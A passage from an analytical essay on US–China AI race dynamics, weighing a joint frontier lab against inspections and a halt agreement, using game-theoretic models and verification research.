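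If China isn't racing, a joint lab is better understood as a precaution against a future race. Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. But the precaution has to justify the burden of a merger, and two countries that aren't yet racing may be able to reassure each other with something much less demanding.

### How a race erodes safety

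*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of the second step. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

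A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it measures how much each team minds another team winning. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers another team's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the lead. If it chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth s − D to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most D/e, so the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and D/e.

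With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The follower could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.05, which would give it a 5% chance of success. It gains just as much by letting the leader win, because it values the leader's success at a fifth of its own, and a fifth of 0.25 is 0.05. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of 0.3. Losing would be worth only 0.1 to the follower, so it would overtake. The leader therefore has to stay at 0.25.

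Cooperation can change either number:

| What the two labs do | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Compete, but mind losing half as much | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Share research but stay separate | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Share research and mind losing half as much | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Merge, with no other competitor | None | None | 1 | 0% |

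In this model, sharing research lets the follower catch up, and the leader then has to cut safety to stay in front. Partial pooling can therefore raise the risk, although a full merger removes it. Armstrong and colleagues expect shared discoveries to reduce enmity as well, but enmity would have to fall as fast as the lead to keep safety from falling. In this example, it would have to drop from 0.8 to 0.2 just to bring safety back to 0.25, which is a lot to expect from an exchange of research.

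The zero in the last row also depends on two conditions. First, there must be no third lab. If a third lab trails the merged lab by 0.2 and its aversion to losing is 0.8, safety returns to 0.25. OpenSeek would leave at least two such competitors, Google and Anthropic. Second, the merged lab must know how to make its AI safe given enough time. The model assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, but a real lab might fail even without competitors.

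More information can also raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 75% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 83% if both teams know both capabilities. Adding teams also raises the risk, which reaches 90% with five teams that know no capabilities.

The formula gives some comfort to opponents of pooling as well, because a larger national lead also raises safety.

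Real evidence that competition reduces care is more limited and comes mostly from companies. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to keep superintelligent AI under control, after both team leaders resigned. Several safety researchers who left leading labs that year complained that release dates were taking priority over safety. They were describing rivalry between companies, which may or may not resemble rivalry between states.

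Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add a simpler reason to expect harm. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Defenders of fast development reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may soon need them as assistants, so slowing model development slows safety research too. That reply is somewhat persuasive for technical research, but much less so for laws and international agreements, which faster model development doesn't bring about much sooner.

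### Whether a shared danger restrains rivals

A government that believed a race would probably end in disaster would have a selfish reason to stop. If that reason is strong enough, racing need not make anyone careless, and the joint lab is unnecessary. Models published since 2024 give conflicting results on whether it is strong enough.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Each side cuts its safety work to the minimum because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI is a later one.

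Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches an even bleaker result: making the catastrophe worse does nothing to slow the race. Two countries are close to AGI, which has a value V and costs I to deploy. With probability p it is safe, and the country that deploys second gets a share S of the value. If it isn't safe, both countries suffer a loss C. Their payoffs are:

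- **First to deploy:** (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)C − I
- **Second:** SpV − (1 − p)C

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)p). Suppose that deployment costs 10, the probability of safety is 0.8 and the second country gets nothing. A country then deploys if AGI is worth more than 12.5, whether it would lose 100 or 1,000 in a catastrophe. But it expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 37.5 in the first case or 262.5 in the second. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this break-even value the "suicide region", because both countries rush to deploy even though the one that deploys expects to lose.

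A country that thinks itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of safety at 0.8, its rival's at 0.7 and the loss from a catastrophe at 100, letting the rival go first adds an expected loss of 10, equal to the cost of deployment. The threshold then falls to zero, and the country would deploy an AGI of no value to keep its rival from deploying a less safe one. Tan thinks even a limited AI disaster wouldn't remove this incentive, because the winner would still take everything.

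The weak point in Tan's comparison is that it leaves out the option of neither country deploying. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, so a country can only choose to go first or second. In an earlier RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, both sides choose before the race begins, and, as Tan acknowledges, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. So a shared danger can restrain countries, but only while each believes that the other might still stop.

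Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China can still stop. They call the situation a trust dilemma: each side prefers mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. They and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum both give illustrative payoffs, of which mainly the order matters:

| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race |
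|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman rate racing alone far below mutual restraint, because even the winner risks a war, an AI it can't control, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. If one takes their numbers literally, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. In the middle row, racing never leaves a country worse off, so a nervous government would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that restraint by one country makes the other less likely to race, which their table doesn't capture.

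Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could conclude that it should race. Suppose the US government believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if an agreement can bring the chance of China building one below 10%, not building becomes the better choice.

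Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add differences in capability. In their model, two states each choose either to pause, which is assumed to be completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it less bad and are nearly equal in capability, both race. Between these cases, under some conditions both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Under others, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. A pause is easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, but harder when the states are nearly equal. The effect of near-equality is another reason to be wary of cooperation that only helps the follower catch up.

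The argument depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is strengthening and cite open letters by scientists as well as opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Polls of Americans are weak evidence of how China's leaders rank the dangers, and those leaders' opinion matters as much as US leaders'.

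Fudenberg and Koh give the most developed account of restraint without an agreement. In their model, two firms can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, and the likelihood of disaster doesn't fall as the gap widens. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end for both.

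If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold back frontier development so that safety can catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are equilibria, so two firms might race only because each expects the other to.

If the two firms start level with each other and with safety, both do better by keeping pace with safety once the effective rate of disaster reaches (1 − g)(a − b), which is the growth in profit they give up by slowing down. Here g is safety's speed as a fraction of the maximum, a is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and b is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If g is 0.5, a is 50% a year and b is 30% a year, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.2, or a disaster rate of about 10% a year.

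In this model, a firm gains little by breaking away, because its rival sees the move and follows. If firms can hide progress inside their labs, one can build up a lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of a rival's capability raises the risk, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't react afterwards. Real labs and governments can react, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point.

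Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China. A state may fear conquest as well as lost income, which would make falling behind much worse for it than for a firm. Still, if the model applies to states, a joint project would matter most at intermediate risk, where the two sides need some way to settle on restraint. At high risk, they would slow down even without a joint project.

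### The risk of a first strike

For the third step, Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption that makes racing attractive, which is that superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority. That would require defeating a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would regard the project as a threat to its existence. Rather than submit permanently, it might launch a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. It would have to do so before the project was finished.

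They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there is no race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time for safety. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict.

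The two dangers together make a stronger case for pooling than either does alone. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safest when the leader is far ahead, but a large lead might provoke an attack. A country that develops AI by itself can't reduce one danger without increasing the other.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would go to war over data centres. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either nuclear power attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

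*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes threatening attack to prevent a race. Each country would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, so nobody would try to build it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets.

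If the threat isn't credible as a deterrent, the danger of a first strike is also smaller, though not negligible. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. They also mention Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. An AI race could worsen a crisis there, which seems a more plausible route to war than a missile strike on Californian data centres.

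In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. This strategy requires no cooperation. A more resilient industry would presumably be a less tempting target.

The war argument also supports some kinds of pooling and counts against others. An alliance that pooled its chips without China would increase the lead that China fears. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, which would start without China, has this problem. A US-Chinese lab would avoid it but would leave Russia, another nuclear power, behind.

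### What free copying leaves out

Goldstein and Salib base the fourth step on free copying. They argue that if the leader always shares its best AI, neither country gains a military advantage from it.

Sharing the prize also makes a race safer in other models. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the Armstrong model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise reduces effective enmity but does not change the leader's advantage. If the two labs with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8 pledged half the prize to causes that both valued as highly as their own success, enmity would fall to 0.4 and safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. If they regarded the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity would be 0.5 and safety 0.4. So in this model, sharing the profits from AI is much safer than sharing the research.

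Tan similarly finds that if the second country receives half the value of AGI, neither has any reason to go first and the rush disappears. Less than half can be enough. With a deployment cost of 10, a 0.8 chance of safety and a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, the second country must receive 40% for the two to wait as long as is best for them jointly. If the loss is 1,000, it must receive 49%.

A free copy of the weights doesn't deliver 40% of the value, because running the model takes compute. Goldstein and Salib therefore also want to split inference compute, and they warn of a country that could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival. The real gap is much smaller, but on Epoch AI's figures for compute added since 2022 (72% in the United States, about 10% in China), the United States could still run about seven times as many copies of a shared model. If those copies did AI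 research, the United States might also get the next model first, unless the joint lab controlled all such work.

On these figures, China has about 12% of the two countries' combined compute. As a rough test, suppose each country's share of the benefits matched its share of the chips. In Tan's model, free copying would then raise the value at which a country rushes to deploy from 12.5 to about 16.5. The two countries together would want to wait until the value reached 62.5, so copying alone removes very little of the pressure to rush.

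This test may be too harsh, since the benefits of AI aren't exactly proportional to compute. A country needs to discover a drug or a flaw in an enemy's software only once, and a modest number of chips might be enough. Running a large part of the economy, or a fleet of autonomous weapons, takes far more chips. Free copying therefore comes closest to removing the prize if governments mainly fear a single breakthrough, and does much less if they fear that a rival will run many more AI systems than they can.

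Splitting compute equally among the countries would solve the problem, but the United States would have to hand over about 43% of its compute. It would also have to supply China with the chips that US export controls are meant to keep out. Goldstein and Salib call the equal split perhaps their most ambitious condition, but without it the fourth step mostly fails.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there may be no decisive advantage to share. A country might need to be fifteen AI generations ahead to dominate its rivals, not just one. Such a lead would be hard to build while competitors can steal the leader's model weights or train their own models on its answers. If this is right, governments have less reason to race than they think. But governments act on what they believe, so a joint lab could still calm the race even if no such advantage exists.

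### Whether it takes a joint project

Even if sharing AI would calm a race, the two countries could instead agree not to build the most dangerous systems. Goldstein and Salib reject this because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines, faster science and economic growth. By contrast, when the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons under the New START treaty, they could spend the money on something else.

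Katzke and Futerman think countries would lose little by banning superintelligence projects. In their view, such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and have little connection to the rest of the economy, so countries could ban it and check that the ban held. That is hard to reconcile with current practice, in which companies sell their frontier models as general-purpose products and improve them step by step, with no step clearly the start of a superintelligence project. Still, a limit set just above today's models would preserve most of the benefits people already get from AI. How much countries would give up depends on where governments set the limit, and neither pair settles that.

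Countries could also share only what makes AI safer. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish what it learns about preventing that. In the Armstrong model, the risk falls when safety precautions slow developers down less, whereas sharing general research can increase it. Safety research is hard to separate from general research, since a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful.

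Finally, some dangers don't come from a race between countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AGI, and a joint lab would help most with two of them, preventive war and the hurried development of AI that escapes control. The other three are that someone might use a perfectly obedient AGI to seize power, that people might gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back, and that a series of rapid disruptions might overwhelm institutions. All three could happen with a single lab and no foreign rival, though a less hurried lab would give governments more time to prepare.

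## Secret national projects and the problem of verification

A joint lab that worked more slowly for the sake of safety would also be easier to overtake. The plan by Goldstein and Salib works only while neither country has better models than the joint lab. If one country secretly built a better model, the other could not tell from inside the lab.

Each member would be tempted to start a secret national project, because it would have researchers in the lab, know its methods and receive its models. Starting from these, the project would need to add only a little to have the best AI in the world. Even a member that meant to keep the bargain might start one as insurance, because it would know that its partner had the same opportunity. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A saw the same problem in letting Chinese and American officials work in each other's labs. Both governments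 would learn of any very efficient new algorithm, and each could then run it without telling the other.

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, which fits this case with the joint lab as leader and the secret project as follower. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month. The leader stays ahead indefinitely only if it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone.

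Suppose the joint lab gains 10 points of capability a month and a secret project outside it could gain 4 without help. In Gan's main example, learning closes about 10.6% of the gap each month, so the lab's lead would settle at about 56 points, or nearly six months of its own progress. A member with people inside the lab might learn ten times as fast, and the lab's lead over that member's secret project would settle at 17 days of progress. If the lab then slowed to 3 points a month because its models had begun to look dangerous, the outside project would overtake it after about 18 months, and the member's project after about eight weeks. Apart from the 10.6%, these figures are illustrative, but they show how slowing down for safety could erase the lead that reassures the lab's members. To slow down safely, the lab would need some way to check for secret projects.

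### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of compute are what their owners claim, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The second task matters more for a joint lab, because a secret national project would be undeclared. It is also harder, because inspectors can prove a violation by finding one hidden site, but no number of clean inspections can prove that there are none. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of verifying negative claims among the main challenges.

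Compute is the natural starting point for verification because frontier developers can't do without it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also argues. New chips are fairly easy to track, because so few companies make them, or the memory and machinery they require, that inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a data centre. Older chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). But knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them.

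Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is nearly twice the number planned for Colossus 2, though the untraced chips presumably have many owners.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. These visits, with cameras to watch the chips afterwards, could show that declared chips stay where they should be, but not that a country had declared all its chips.

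Governments can use satellite images and electricity records to find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites look and consume power much like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their figure for satellites comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Satellite images and electricity records also don't show what the chips are computing.

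To check that a known site trained the model its owner described, inspectors could rerun parts of the declared training run on machines that both sides trust and compare the results. Power meters and devices that record traffic between chips could help show whether the data centre also did undeclared work. Baker and colleagues think these checks are achievable, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the equipment, and a determined state could probably defeat the current versions. Even a perfect check would confirm only that a developer had followed a technical rule, such as a limit on compute, and not that the rule made the model safe.

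Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so Scher and Thiergart expect them to be critical if governments need inspections soon. Both methods could reveal any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A joint lab could help because it would employ many of each country's best researchers, so each side might notice if its partner kept the best ones at home. This advantage will shrink as AI does more of the research.

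All of these checks involve what Harack and colleagues call a transparency-security tradeoff. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see military or commercial secrets.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the whole approach. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories and talent. It adds that China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. The institute is right that counting models would be pointless, since anyone with the weights can copy them, but inspectors would instead count two of the inputs it names, chips and factories.

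### Why inspections may stop working

Gan mainly asks how long an agreement that inspectors can check today would last. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop making their AI more capable for three years, while both continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up.

A secret project that starts when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up, twice the follower's lag, because the follower has less and less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A project that starts later begins at the same level of capability with much more compute. It needs 8.61 months to catch up if it starts one year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it starts two years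 in, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

Gan then works out how much inspection the two countries would be willing to pay for. Each gets 2.5 units of value if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if the other finds out in time and restarts its own programme, the cheat gets only 1.0. Compared with complying, cheating gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it doesn't, so a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%, which costs more:

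| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Cost of inspection to each country | Value of complying after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement is worth keeping as long as the last column is at least 1.0, the value of racing. It falls to that level at month 18.9, when the leader has 6.89 months to respond. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it. The date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions:

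| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

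In the last case, the follower is still six months behind but catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example.

These dates aren't forecasts. Gan acknowledges that the figures for how much the countries value survival and control aren't based on evidence, and takes several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The direction of change is more reliable, since the response time shrinks in every version that has any to begin with. Gan presents the result as a test for Plan A, which Gan says includes a five-year pause from 2035.

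A 32% chance of discovery may also be too low. It deters a government that weighs gains and losses as the model assumes, but one that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68% of the time. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% would take six times as much inspection, which is more than three times what the two countries would pay for.

The agreement is also hard to enforce when a race would be very dangerous. In one version of the model, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after discovering that another party has cheated. The risk of being caught therefore doesn't deter cheating. The agreement becomes enforceable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and it lapses after 10.4 months.

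Gan's results for equal rivals imply that a joint lab would make a later pause harder to enforce. If two countries have the same capability, a secret project takes the lead as soon as it makes any progress, so an agreement to pause can hold only if a small lead doesn't matter. The agreement lasts 12.4 months if it takes a 12-month lead to be decisive, but it can't start at all if six months is enough. A joint lab would bring its members closer in capability by giving them the same models and much of the same knowledge, and Goldstein and Salib would also give them equal inference compute.

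*Additional research for Plan A* describes a related objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. During a slowdown, companies would accumulate what Davidson calls "dry tinder", compute that they could quickly turn to capabilities research if the agreement collapsed. The paper suggests a version of the plan that relies mainly on limiting compute. In Gan's model, a limit that stopped compute from growing would also stop the response time from shrinking. But countries would have to give up some of the economic benefits of more chips, which Plan A is meant to preserve.

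### Whether good inspections make the lab unnecessary

The need for verification creates a dilemma for supporters of a joint lab. The lab works only if inspectors can rule out secret projects, because otherwise a member may secretly be ahead of it. But if inspectors can rule them out, the two countries could agree on limits and have the inspectors check them, without merging any labs.

Inspections find large sites more easily than small ones, and how small a site they must be able to find depends on the agreement. A secret project would probably need a very large cluster to overtake a joint lab with the world's largest stock of compute, but it could exceed a low limit on compute with a small one. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would take about three days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MAGIC's moratorium, and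 about eight years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. Inspectors who could find every site with 100,000 chips, but not every site with 10,000, might therefore be good enough for a joint lab or a high limit but not for a low limit.

So a joint lab could work in some circumstances where a low limit would not, which weakens the dilemma. However, it would have to keep advancing quickly enough that no small secret project could catch up. If the lab stopped at a level it considered safe, a secret project could overtake it with about as much compute as it would take to break a limit set at that level. The lab was meant to let developers slow down and be more cautious, but it would need less verification than a strict limit only while it gave up much of that caution.

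Governments will need better verification whichever option they choose. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together on the technical side. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent by running verification experiments together during the Cold War. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that even a purely American project develop verification technology and keep the option of stopping.

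### Inspectors or a joint lab

The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons and helps them use nuclear technology peacefully. Belfield would pair his proposed allied partnership with an "International AI Agency" that has the same two tasks. The agency would start by testing frontier models, then monitor whether national regulators met common standards, and eventually inspect data centres. Under a separate agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

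Belfield argues that AI chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters monitor has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. An inspectorate would also require less of its members than a joint lab, because they would not have to merge companies, agree on one model's values or teach a rival their methods. Still, Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

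Supporters of a joint lab can reply that inspections mostly restrict a country, whereas a joint lab gives it benefits it would lose by leaving. In Gan's model, matched safety research raises the value of complying by only 4%, from 2.5 to 2.6, but makes the agreement last six and a half months longer. Shared medicines or models worth the same amount would have the same effect if a country that cheated lost access to them. But a country with a secret project could keep receiving the lab's benefits until it was caught. If a country that cheated successfully also kept the benefits, those benefits would shorten the response time the agreement needs by only about half as much.

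Countries could also share the benefits of AI without a joint lab. Belfield's agency would promote research and access to AI, and it could offer members chips. Chips would be a strong incentive for India or the EU countries, which depend on imports, but a weaker one for China, which makes some of its own, and they would do little to influence the United States, whose companies already own most of the world's AI compute. The incentive would therefore be weakest for the two countries whose secret projects matter most. A joint lab would have more to offer China, though it is harder to see what it would offer the United States beyond reassurance.

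### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from misaligned AI, has drafted an agreement that would stop frontier development instead of pooling it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China through a joint council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as MAGIC's, with no exception for a central project. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

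Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper limit. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones. It could respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and ultimately by disrupting the offending project.

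The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, by which time satellites might no longer find the site. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to check that the research had stopped. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

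A joint lab would teach each member how to overtake the others, and a halt removes that temptation. But if everyone else had stopped at a low level of AI capability, a fairly small secret project could take the lead. Countries would also keep their chips, so one that openly abandoned the agreement might advance quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, so that any country that broke away might need a decade to rebuild. They chose the milder version so that people could keep using today's AI.

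They also acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They concede that there is no political will for such an agreement yet. Delay makes an agreement harder, because their rules mainly control training. Once developers have models that can do much of AI research by themselves, inspectors would also have to control how people run those models, which would be far more intrusive.

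The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift it once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agreed on methods that work for superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse. They also suggest a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI as a condition, so they would postpone a joint project rather than rule it out.

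## The security objection that pooling helps a military rival

A country can leave a joint lab, but it can't make its former partner's researchers forget what they learned there. Critics of pooling see that as a reason never to start, even if inspectors could rule out secret projects. Belfield, for one, would keep China out of an allied partnership for fear of espionage and theft. The objection has four steps:

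1. Frontier AI has military uses.
2. Researchers who work together pass on knowledge, models or equipment that their governments can't take back.
3. A rival government can use these for weapons, surveillance or cyberattacks.
4. Pooling therefore strengthens a military rival.

The fourth step also requires that the rival gain something it would not soon have had anyway, and that this gain outweigh whatever the other partner gets in return.

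Supporters of pooling mostly accept that frontier models will have military uses. Goldstein and Salib expect these to be powerful, although they think the civilian uses will matter more. The same general-purpose model can do both kinds of work, so a lab can't share only the civilian capabilities. The objection is strongest for cyberattacks, because anyone with a copy of a model that is good at finding software flaws can start looking for targets almost at once. An autonomous weapon also needs sensors, hardware and soldiers trained to use it, and the rival may lack those rather than the model.

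### How far knowledge, models and chips travel

Published research reaches a rival whether or not anyone collaborates. A joint project adds little to that, except perhaps speed.

Tacit know-how is what people learn by doing a job and seldom write down, such as how to keep thousands of chips running together for months, or when to abandon a training run. People pass it on by working side by side, and take it with them when they change jobs. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who founded a startup in China, told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. This was a sales pitch, and Ding evidently didn't rely on memory alone, because he also took thousands of pages of Google's documents.

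A better example of know-how spreading is Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most prominent American venture in Chinese AI software. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 one of its teams introduced residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical and that developers everywhere adopted. The institute helped a Chinese industry grow and gave American companies one of their basic tools, and neither effect could be reversed now. But few people in 1998 thought of AI as a strategic technology, so the benefits of that exchange don't show that a similar one would be safe today.

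Model weights are the easiest of all to transfer, and nobody can recall a copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours.

Chips can't be copied, and an owner who rents out remote access to them can cut a partner off. If the chips are on the partner's territory, though, the partner can keep them.

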